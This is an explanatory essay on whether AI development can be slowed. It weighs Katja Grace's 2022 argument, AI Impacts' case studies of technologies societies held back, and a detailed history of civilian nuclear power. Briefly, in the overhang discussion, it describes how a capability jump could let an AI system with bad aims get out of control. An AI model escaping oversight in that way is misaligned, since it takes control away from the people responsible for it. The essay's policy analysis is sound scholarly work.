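# Technologies that societies declined or delayed, and what they show about slowing AI

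## The 2022 argument that slowing AI deserves consideration

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology, or to do so later or less than one could. Development here means making a technology work, and biologists restrain it when they agree not to run a certain class of experiment. Deployment means putting a technology to use, and a government restrains it when it could build nuclear power stations but builds gas plants instead. Restraint can come about because legislatures pass bans, funders withdraw money, ethics boards refuse permission, or a practice comes to seem disreputable. A moratorium is a halt for a limited time, by agreement or by order, and people call it *de facto* when no law declares it.

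Some researchers fear that frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. If they are right, extra time to solve that problem would matter a lot. Yet many people who shared the fear also thought that slowing AI was impossible, because a technology this valuable would arrive whatever anyone did. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, Katja Grace replied that societies often delay or decline valuable technologies, and that slowing AI therefore deserves serious thought.

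### The belief in dispute

The best-known statement of technological inevitability is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order these capabilities will arrive, so one can accept it in full and still think that a policy could delay a particular technology by decades.

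Bostrom also describes a stronger claim, about policy. A policymaker proposes to cut funding for a research field because of what might one day grow out of it. Scientists and their public advocates answer that the cut is futile because, if the technology is feasible, somebody will develop it regardless of one policymaker's scruples. They add that the more powerful the capabilities it promises, the surer we can be that somebody will want them. Grace reads Bostrom as illustrating this position and apparently rejecting it. The point about powerful capabilities matters most for AI, since it implies that the most powerful technologies are the hardest to stop. If it were true, we should not find many cases where people gave up a large benefit out of caution, so history can provide evidence against it.

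### The objections Grace was answering

Four months before her post, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay on the same question, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio. It opens with the case for slowing AI. Alexander asks the reader to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one happy "fossil fuel community" whose members go to the same parties and swap jobs. He says AI safety works this way, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies building the technology. Perhaps, he suggests, people who think AI could end the world should be less friendly with the people building it, or should press for regulation. Even clumsy rules might work, since the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had, as he put it, effectively stopped those industries.

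Alexander then raised objections to the idea, which Grace reduces to three. The first was an arms race. A safety movement based in the United States would mostly slow American companies, especially the most careful ones, so reckless builders would develop advanced AI first. This is an example of race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to go faster or take more risk because others might win. The second was that a worldwide agreement, the obvious way out of a race, looks very hard to reach when some of the countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. (Any such agreement would also need verification, a way for the parties to check that the others are complying.) The third was that a campaign to slow AI would alienate the people who build it. They were on good terms with the people who worry about it, which helped to get safety taken seriously inside the companies, and the campaign would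 look like a betrayal.

A bleaker objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early writers to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone. He argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Chips are widely available, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them, so two years after the leader could build a fatal system, five others could too. In his view, restraint by the leaders would only delay the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

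Grace had heard many other objections to slowing AI. Some people argued that regulators would not understand the technology, or that advanced AI might protect humanity from other catastrophes, so delaying it would make humanity less safe overall. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would lead AI researchers to see people concerned with safety as enemies and Luddites. Some of these objections imply that slowing AI would achieve nothing, and others that it would do harm.

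### Grace's argument

Grace defines slowing dangerous AI broadly. It can mean a general drop in the pace of progress, as would follow from a fall in funding; a shift of people and money away from the work that leads most directly to danger; or a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which for some systems might mean a permanent halt. By this definition, a rule that makes developers prove safety first counts as slowing AI, even if the people who wrote it had no wish to slow anything. In 2022 she found that people were not thinking about doing any of this deliberately and soon, although they already tried not to speed AI up and some planned for coordination later.

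Grace begins with technologies that nobody has a reason to build. Her deliberately silly example is a machine that sprays excrement in your eyes, which engineers could make but have no economic incentive to. If a superintelligence built with present knowledge would very probably kill everyone, including its makers, then nobody has a reason to build that either, and people would do so only by mistake. An opponent could object, as Grace recognizes, that the builders may not believe in the danger, or may expect the harm to come late enough that they still benefit personally. So she turns to technologies that are economically valuable.

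She lists cases where she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have made research or uptake drastically slower than it could have been. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives, the cloning and genetic alteration of humans, geoengineering, recreational drugs, and nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons. The list also includes early work on recombinant DNA, where researchers organised a moratorium and then agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, and a large part of medical research. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

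Grace's list is suggestive but rough evidence. She offers the entries as guesses, and says of the weapons that "maybe these just aren't useful", in which case nobody resisted much. She does not estimate how long each delay lasted or what would have happened without the worry. The list also mixes halted research with working products that some countries decline to buy. But the futility claim is sweeping, so a few solid entries would be enough to weaken it.

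A second kind of evidence comes from valuable technologies that were delayed without anyone trying to delay them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness at the time. If something as valuable as penicillin could go undeveloped for eleven years, the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose, and Grace concludes that people make real choices despite them. One could object that few people recognised penicillin's value in 1928, whereas investors in AI are intensely focused on its potential value. The case is better evidence that valuable technologies can arrive late by accident than that anyone could have delayed penicillin deliberately.

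Grace points out that people coordinate all the time without a treaty, though critics tended to picture one that every country signs while having every incentive to cheat. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody can see that it is a bad idea, and hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in public, though many find it handsome, because it would be odd. Rules about what one may say in public spread because people punish violations and also punish those who fail to punish them, and these rules can hold even if only a small core believes in the reasons for them. If the danger from AI is real and widely understood, good information might produce much of the coordination needed. Failing that, a general sense that the work is bad might reduce the number of people willing to do it, or many places might adopt similar local laws without a central plan.

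The sand comparison fits AI less well than it seems to, because AI arrives in steps rather than all at once. Each slightly better system is useful and very probably harmless, and builders disagree about when the next step becomes dangerous. If only private judgement restrains them, the least worried builder sets the pace. Grace does allow that irrational people, and people with unusual values, would need to be handled by other means, such as stigma and law. It is less clear whether these would restrain a determined rival abroad. She answers the arms-race objection itself with a set of simple game models in which racing is the best response only for some values of the risk.

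The practical measures she proposes are fairly mundane, and she regrets that the phrase "slow down AI" makes people think of sabotage. Researchers and funders could decline to advance the field and could try to persuade others to do the same. Laboratories could agree in advance how to respond to defined situations, including by pausing a line of work. Governments could restrict compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI systems and the chips that supply it. Journals could withhold details, as the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to keep their nuclear research from helping Germany.

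Grace answers the worry about alienating AI researchers by pointing out that most of them do not want to destroy the world either. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, so a request for caution is largely a request for something they also want. The companies might retaliate, but people should call that worry a fear of punishment rather than accuse the cautious side of breaking faith. Grace also thinks regulators' ignorance is little obstacle if the aim is only to slow a broad area down, since badly made rules do that every day. Such rules probably would slow AI, but they might slow the safest work most, which was Alexander's worry.

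Grace argues that delaying AI by even a couple of years might be quite valuable. Research on safety and policy would continue in the meantime. One year of delay gives eight billion people another year each, and only a tiny fraction of that time would need to be spent on the problem. Relations between governments change, and so does public opinion, sometimes within weeks, as it did in February 2020. She also doubts that a year or two is the right scale. Her impression is that regulation or general distaste often slows things by much more than that, which can be checked against the history of particular technologies.

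She is undecided on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses that some are. Her main point is that people should think about it. Her underlying complaint is that people applied a double standard. The same people who worked enthusiastically for a decade and a half on the enormously difficult problem of designing a safe superintelligence treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason to stop thinking about it.

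### Collecting the cases

AI Impacts set out to check the list of guesses through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a resisted temptation as a case in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This excludes a country that drops a weapon because it does not work, since the country had little value to gain. It also excludes a company that drops a product for fear of being sued, since that harm would fall on the company itself.

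AI Impacts uses the narrow definition because it wants to know when large, concrete incentives give way to ethical concerns, to risks borne by people with no recourse, or to risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. The last category includes an AI company whose leaders think the fears are overblown, a situation Grace's useless machine could not cover. The method is to gather possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, pick a promising one, and then answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. In October 2023 the guide with those questions was still marked as forthcoming.

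By then the group had investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a tenfold range for the value forgone in each.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
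| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and warning shots |
| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose) | Drug companies and research ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards face lopsided blame, which slows research |

In the nuclear row, a "warning shot" is an accident or scandal that turns opinion or policy against a technology but falls short of the worst feared. The sums are large enough to cast doubt on the view that nobody passes up economic gains. They are also very different in kind. The geoengineering figure, for example, is a benefit that lies mostly in the future, so the temptation is not yet at its strongest.

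Besides the three, AI Impacts lists about a dozen cases that it calls plausible but has not investigated. They include human genetic engineering, fracking, several classes of weapon, airships, nuclear explosions for construction, and the dietary rules found in most human cultures. A separate list covers odd cases in which someone passed up an apparent gain for other reasons, such as the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War, and the "AI winters" when funding for the field dried up. Anyone who cites the project as evidence of a long record of resisted temptations relies mostly on cases it has not investigated.

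Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, was assembling a parallel survey at the same time, and Grace took some of her examples from his spreadsheet. His survey is broader than that of AI Impacts. It covers delays from any cause, including legal confusion, bureaucratic infighting and failure to notice an opportunity, as well as deliberate abandonment. The abandoned projects include radiological "death dust" weapons, Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. Maas argues that people underrate how common restraint is because they remember weapons that exist better than projects that nobody built. Historians may also decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The bias can run the other way too, since people who look for restraint will tend to find it. One of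 Maas's entries attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, though poor batteries are an obvious rival explanation.

Maas thinks the record should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraint as an option. He does not conclude that restraint on AI would be easy or wise, and he notes that some conditions that helped in the past are weak or missing for AI: a long development period with no profitable uses, a single institution in charge, and strong public aversion.

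### Whether delay would do any good

Whether a technology can be slowed and whether it should be are separate questions that are easily confused. The vaccine trials are evidence that institutions can hold back something of enormous value, but AI Impacts' own estimate of the resulting deaths suggests that doing so was a mistake. One objection to slowing AI bears on both questions, because it casts doubt on whether a pause would produce any lasting delay.

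Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of Grace's post, put it in terms of an overhang. During a pause on building larger systems, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, companies can use all of these advances at once, so capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. A sudden jump leaves less time to notice trouble and makes it easier for a system with bad aims to get out of control. Shah added that restrictions would probably constrain companies with safety teams but not those that claim to be building mere tools.

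Grace's post considers arguments of this kind. One is that moving fast now might make progress smoother. Another is that if AI can only be slowed by a limited amount, it may be better to save the slowing for the period just before the dangerous systems, when safety researchers could work on more advanced AI. She finds these arguments plausible and "also plausibly wrong", and knows of no decisive analysis, which is an honest answer but does little to rebut them.

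Suppose that the compute a company can afford doubles every year, and that everyone pauses for two years while chips keep improving as before. Afterwards, companies can quadruple the scale of their systems at once, which brings them level with where they would have been without the pause, but never ahead. The drawback is that the jump is abrupt, which has to be weighed against two years in which the more dangerous systems did not exist. A pause could lead to *more* capable AI at some later date only if it sped something up, and *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether it would. If companies short of compute put their effort into efficient algorithms, and those algorithms also work at large scale, the eventual jump could overshoot. The essay replies that companies have every reason to seek better algorithms whether or not they can get more chips, so it is hard to see why a limit would produce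 ideas they would otherwise have neglected. It expresses little confidence in this view, and says that contrary opinions from people at the major laboratories would change it. The reply seems to me the more natural reading of how companies behave, but nobody in the exchange offers data.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses economics to study the value of delay. It compares two ways of learning about a technology's benefits and dangers. The first is "learning by doing", which here means learning from scaling the technology up, rather than the more common meaning of a fall in cost as more of it is built. The second is learning by waiting, where the scale stays fixed and understanding improves with time. In the paper's model, scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, but waiting postpones the gains.

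In a made-up example, a technology is equally likely to be benign or harmful, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Over a ten-year period, it yields a benefit of 10 a year if benign and does 6 a year in damage if harmful. Releasing it immediately is worth 20 on average. If waiting a year reveals which it is, society can release it only if it is benign, and the average rises to 45. If waiting reveals nothing and society releases it anyway, the average falls to 18. The case for delay therefore depends on how much society can learn just by waiting. People who want to slow AI now and those who want to save the slowing for later also disagree about this.

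In the model, a firm chooses how fast to scale a technology, and it either feels the harms less than society does or gains more from success. The regulator may know less than the firm and does not know exactly what the firm wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. This is a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which changes as evidence comes in, with no penalty for staying below it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose herself, given what she knows. This works because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. If it goes slower than the cap allows, it must have seen, or expect to see, something that would make society want to go slower too. When the set of possible scales is finite, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later.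 The argument extends to cases where time can be spent reducing the harms, for example through safety research, so that waiting does more than allow evidence to come in.

None of this is evidence that anyone could impose such a cap on AI, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should lie, who should decide it and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they also judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, arguing that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

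### Reception

People in the circle Grace was addressing have since judged her post highly influential, though these are impressions and nobody has measured its influence. One reviewer, who had been hesitant about a draft, recalled that many people changed strategy around when the post appeared, and that slowing AI became a much more common goal. The same reviewer ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 but had misgivings about the advocacy that followed. Much of that advocacy rested on lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, and similar arguments would count against many technologies that turned out well.

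Some of the discussion has since moved from whether to slow AI to how. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* finds significant drawbacks in taxes on AI output, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training. It recommends several layers of restriction, starting with a hard cap on the compute that AI companies devote to their own research, to slow the improvement of algorithms. The cap would slow the growth of part of the stock that Shah expected to build up during an ordinary pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that what seems politically feasible has also been shifting, and cite a 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV called for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

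## Civilian nuclear power

Nuclear power has the longest record of the three cases AI Impacts investigated, and governments have treated it differently enough that countries can be compared with one another. A reactor splits uranium atoms, the heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine. The fuel is cheap. Building the plant accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of its electricity, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Safety adds a lot to the building cost, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down and can melt and release radioactive material if the cooling fails. A government can therefore stop nuclear power without banning it, by making plants much slower or more expensive to build.

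### Four countries

In *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), AI Impacts uses four countries to represent four kinds of response.

| Country | Who decided | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | National government | Building programme after the 1973 oil crisis | Reactors supply about 70% of electricity |
| United States | Federal safety regulators, with courts and some states | Licensing rules that raised the cost of building | Older plants supply about 20%; almost nobody builds new ones |
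| Germany | Federal government and parliament | Phase-out law after the 2011 Fukushima accident | Last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Italy | Voters | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | All four plants closed by 1990 |

Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the French programme, which is named after him, without any public or parliamentary debate. Large protests against it achieved much less than protests in other countries. France shows that a rich democracy could get most of its electricity from reactors, so the other three countries were not held back by unworkable technology.

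German opposition began with a dispute over one proposed plant, at Wyhl, and grew into national organisations, including the Green Party. No new construction started after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided on a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government later reversed. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, Merkel's government changed course again and set a closing date of 2022. Reactors had been supplying about a fifth of German electricity. The Russian invasion of Ukraine postponed the last closures by a few months.

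Italy held its first referendum on nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Voters answered three technical questions about nuclear law rather than a direct question about a ban, and the anti-nuclear side won each with 70 to 80 per cent. A government elected in 2008 wanted to build reactors again and called the earlier decision a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, 94 per cent of those who voted rejected its plan. AI Impacts converts the €50 billion into €1.8 billion a year, but it would be €2.4 billion a year if spread over the 21 years from 1987 to 2008. The €50 billion estimate is weak evidence because it comes from politicians who were arguing for new reactors.

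### How American plants became too expensive to build

The American case is harder to follow because nobody decided to stop building reactors. Nuclear power remained legal and the federal government supported it, but utilities have completed only two reactors that they began building after 1978, both at the Vogtle site in Georgia. AI Impacts describes the result as almost a *de facto* moratorium.

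Opposition began with local protest. In the early 1960s, campaigners stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco and close to the San Andreas fault. Their concern was reasonable, because designers of nuclear plants had not previously taken earthquakes into account. Such campaigns grew into national organisations, which never defeated nuclear power in national politics but could delay individual plants. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* quotes the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, on why costs were rising. The commission's reasons included new environmental laws, more numerous and longer public hearings as more objectors intervened, and the *Calvert Cliffs* court decision of 1971, which required an environmental review of every plant. According to *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, in the same series, that ruling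 delayed every reactor then on order or under construction.

Safety rules tightened at the same time. The number of the regulator's guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, put barriers between main and backup equipment so that one fire could not disable both, and shield machinery from flying fragments. IFP cites an industry estimate that over the 1970s these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work. Many of the rules addressed real dangers that earlier designers had missed, but regulators also had a reason to keep adding more. AI Impacts notes in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but give them little credit for approving something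 that goes well.

The new rules often applied to plants already half built. An engineer can easily allow for a pipe to pass through a beam on paper, but once the beam is in place, someone has to cut it, reinforce it or reroute the pipe, and other crews may have to stop work until that is done. A site could employ 5,000 people, so each change was expensive. A 1980 study of craft workers at nuclear sites found that each lost 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work.

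The minimum time needed to build a plant rose from about four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s, and most reactors took longer. Delay alone costs money, because the utility pays interest on what it has already spent and has no electricity to sell. If it borrows at 10 per cent and spends evenly over the construction period, interest adds about 28 per cent to the bill for a five-year build and about 87 per cent for a twelve-year one. The usual measure, "overnight cost", excludes this interest, as if the plant were built in a single night.

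AI Impacts reports that reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Utilities stopped ordering them. With fewer orders, the industry got less of the practice that lowers costs, so new plants remained expensive. AI Impacts thinks this effect was important, and that costs were falling in the usual way until about 1970.

Lack of practice did raise costs, but it explains the period after 1980 better than the one before. Engineers often model learning with a power law, in which cost is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is the total built so far. Each doubling of *x* then cuts the cost by a fixed share, 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. Official guidelines and forecasts for nuclear power put this rate between 1 and 10 per cent. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates,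 Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and estimated a rate of minus 115 per cent, which means that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four main standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. So costs rose in the 1970s even though the industry was getting plenty of practice. Lack of practice did cause problems later. Suppliers left the business, and at Vogtle, misplaced steel reinforcement alone caused a six-month delay.

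AI Impacts is unsure whether anyone intended this outcome. Activists may have pursued higher costs as a strategy, or the regulator may have had no reason to care whether plants got built. Finding out would require establishing the motives of individual officials in the 1960s and 1970s.

### What the restraint cost

To estimate what the United States gave up, AI Impacts imagines that a fifth of its electricity came from cheaply built reactors instead of coal. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so a fifth is 800 million. At a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, this comes to $16 billion a year, about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity.

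AI Impacts uses death rates of 25 per TWh for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear. For 800 TWh a year, these rates give 20,000 annual deaths from coal, 2,400 from gas and 24 from nuclear. Nearly all the fossil-fuel deaths come from air pollution. Avoided carbon emissions would be worth a further $30 billion a year if the reactors replaced coal, or $20 billion if they replaced gas. Together these make up the "tens of billions" in the case study, which is higher than the $1–10 billion in the project's summary table.

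The saving of $20 per megawatt-hour is the least reliable of these numbers. It rests partly on the view of nuclear advocate Jack Devanney that better-regulated reactors could produce electricity for as little as $30, against $50 for coal. It also rests on a calculation by AI Impacts, which starts from about $150 for a new American plant. AI Impacts assumes that construction makes up 80 per cent of this, or $120, and divides that part by four to match South Korean building costs. This lowers the total to $60, which is below the range for coal ($70 to $160) but within the range for gas ($40 to $70).

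The $16 billion saving depends on two conditions. First, better regulation alone would have to bring American costs down to South Korean levels. South Korea's figures come from its nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. That company also designs, builds and runs all the plants, a large difference unrelated to safety rules. Second, the reactors would have to replace coal. By 2022 coal supplied only 20 per cent of American electricity, so they would have had to replace all of it. If they replaced gas, the direct saving would be close to zero. Even for coal, $20 overstates the gain from closing an existing plant, since its owner has already paid to build it and would save only the fuel and running costs.

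The estimate of lives is more reliable. The death rates are broad averages, and a modern American coal plant with good filters would presumably cause fewer deaths than the average. But even if the reactors had replaced only gas, they would have prevented over 2,000 deaths a year, and for most of the period since 1980 the alternative was often coal.

It is less clear that anyone was tempted in the sense AI Impacts' project requires. Most of the benefit would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, and a utility could not charge them for it. A utility that dropped a plant because it had become too expensive was avoiding a loss, not resisting a temptation. If anyone held back, it was the state, which wrote and kept the rules even though it could have had cheaper power and healthier citizens. For AI Impacts, this uncertainty about who could have captured the value is the biggest reason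 to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Germany provides a better test, because its reactors were already built and the arguments over construction costs don't apply. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used hourly records from power plants to train a model to predict how much each plant would produce under given market conditions. They compared the German system after the first closures with a simulated one in which the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. The closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution.

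AI Impacts used an earlier version of this study, which estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, $1.6 billion in operating costs and $1.8 billion in damage from carbon emissions, against $0.2 billion gained from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. The death estimate is plausible if coal replaced only part of the lost output. The closed plants had about 12 gigawatts of capacity, which would produce roughly 84 TWh a year if they ran 80 per cent of the time. The estimate therefore implies about 13 deaths per TWh, half the rate AI Impacts uses for coal.

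The accident risk would have to be many times higher than the usual estimates for the closures to have been worth it on these terms. Germany's elected government still gave up a working technology at a cost of billions a year. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans approved of the phase-out, and suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a death from lung disease to a particular coal plant.

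### Whether economics would have stopped it anyway

Many analysts reject the claim that regulation killed American nuclear power. Energy-cost researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman set out the alternative account in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?* (2011). Utilities had already cancelled about 40 per cent of the reactors they would eventually cancel by the start of 1979, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the country's worst reactor accident until then. They placed their last order in 1978 and cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

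The main reason, on this view, was slower growth in demand. Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year through the 1960s, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 3 per cent. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 per cent or above until at least 1984. Interest rates climbed to about 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, which was ruinous for anyone halfway through building a reactor. A 1978 federal law also opened the market to independent producers, whose investors, unlike a regulated utility, could not pass the cost of a failed project on to customers.

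Records from the time support much of this. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had ordered by September 1974, because demand was weakening and inflation made capital hard to raise. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration, counted 100 cancelled reactors by the end of 1982, or 45 per cent of the capacity ordered. Utilities cited lower forecasts of demand in about half the cases. Lack of finance contributed to 44 cancellations and was the only reason given for 5. Changing regulations contributed to 37 but were never the only reason. Better economics elsewhere contributed to 18, and state authorities refused permission for 6.

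This is strong evidence against the idea that Three Mile Island caused the cancellations. It is much weaker evidence against blaming regulation in general, because most of the growth in the rules came before 1979. The same utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors, although slower demand should have hurt both kinds of plant. The agency explained that reactors suffered more because they took longer to build, needed more capital and had less predictable final costs, all of which regulation had made worse. It concluded that the regulatory climate could not justify a cancellation by itself but could create the conditions for one. Slower demand also raised the cost of reactors, since a utility with too much capacity had good reason to build slowly, and building slowly was more expensive.

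Cheap natural gas helps explain why few American utilities have wanted a reactor in this century and why some shut down reactors that still worked, but it cannot explain why orders stopped in 1978.

Experience abroad might show how much of the cost was avoidable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They found that costs rose much more slowly in many of these countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. Roger Pielke Jr. goes further in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* and argues that the American increase resulted from policy choices, since other countries avoided it.

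In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that overnight costs omit interest, through which long delays add much of their cost. They also accused Lovering and colleagues of selecting their data and ignoring problems with the French figures. Omitting interest probably makes the American record look better than it was, so that objection does little to support the view that costs had to soar in every country. The doubts about the data are more serious. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of safety rules. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group behind the Lovering study, says that dozens of factors may explain the trends, including standard designs, single developers, regulatory stability and demand, but it does not estimate how much each contributed.

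Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled only one part of the plant, the containment building, which is the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They estimate that about 30 per cent of the increase came from safety staff and inspections that interrupted construction. Another 30 per cent came from research and development, chiefly a new design with much thicker steel. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from a decline in workers' output that no rule directly required, caused by problems such as missing materials and low morale.

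IFP stretches the first figure by reporting it as "at least 30%" of the rise in plant costs, because it covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total. The figure also works poorly as a lower or upper bound for the whole plant. Safety's true share of the containment cost could be well over 30 per cent, since the new design was partly for safety and constant rule changes may have caused some of the low morale. The study also begins in 1976, when much of the tightening of regulation had already happened. For the earlier period, IFP cites a 1980 study that blamed regulation for a 176 per cent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

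Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1987. This is consistent with changing rules and rework, but also with bad management. A general decline in construction productivity explains little of the increase. Output per worker fell about 14 per cent across American construction, but it fell five to six times faster on nuclear sites, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island.

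Safety rules were therefore a major cause of the American halt, but probably not enough to cause it alone. Utilities might have paid the higher prices if demand had kept growing at 7 per cent. If plants had stayed as cheap as in 1970, many would have survived the slump, or orders might have resumed after it. The United States is therefore at best a partial case of restraint. Germany and Italy are firmer examples because their governments or voters made a deliberate choice.

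### Three accidents as warning shots

Three Mile Island came too late to explain the missing orders, but it led the regulator to stop issuing operating licences for ten months and to require new evacuation plans. The safety changes that followed added an estimated 10 per cent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 per cent to the cost of materials. Three Mile Island also made people doubt an industry that had told them such an accident could not happen.

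Chernobyl, in 1986, was far worse, and it led to the Italian referendum. The Soviet design lacked protections that were standard in the West, but much of the public took the accident as an argument against all reactors rather than for better ones. Fukushima was closer to a warning shot. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation there, far fewer than the evacuation caused, and estimates of eventual cancer deaths run from zero to a few hundred.

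The severity of a nuclear accident does not predict a country's response very well. France kept its reactors after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Japan shut down its whole fleet after Fukushima and then restarted part of it. South Korea had been aiming for 60 per cent nuclear electricity and stalled at about 30, partly because of a scandal over counterfeit parts. Where an accident led to closure, opponents had usually organised long before. Germany had had an anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and a party that grew out of it sat in parliament. AI Impacts points out that people who already oppose a technology will cite whatever memorable disaster is available, which makes it hard to tell how much the disaster itself changed. Fukushima almost certainly changed policy in Germany, because Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed that decision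 within months of the accident.

### The revival

Some of this restraint has begun to weaken. Deschenes noted in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, that South Korea had put its phase-out on hold and that the United States was funding existing plants at risk of closure. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law. The same month, President Trump signed executive orders that told the American regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Later that year, Italy's cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

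Companies that run data centres have also become a new kind of customer for nuclear power. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had shut in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar deal in October 2025 for a closed plant in Iowa. These companies want large amounts of steady power and will pay extra for it, so more of a reactor's value now goes to buyers who can act to secure it. The main beneficiaries used to be people whose health improved because the air was cleaner, and they could rarely do the same.

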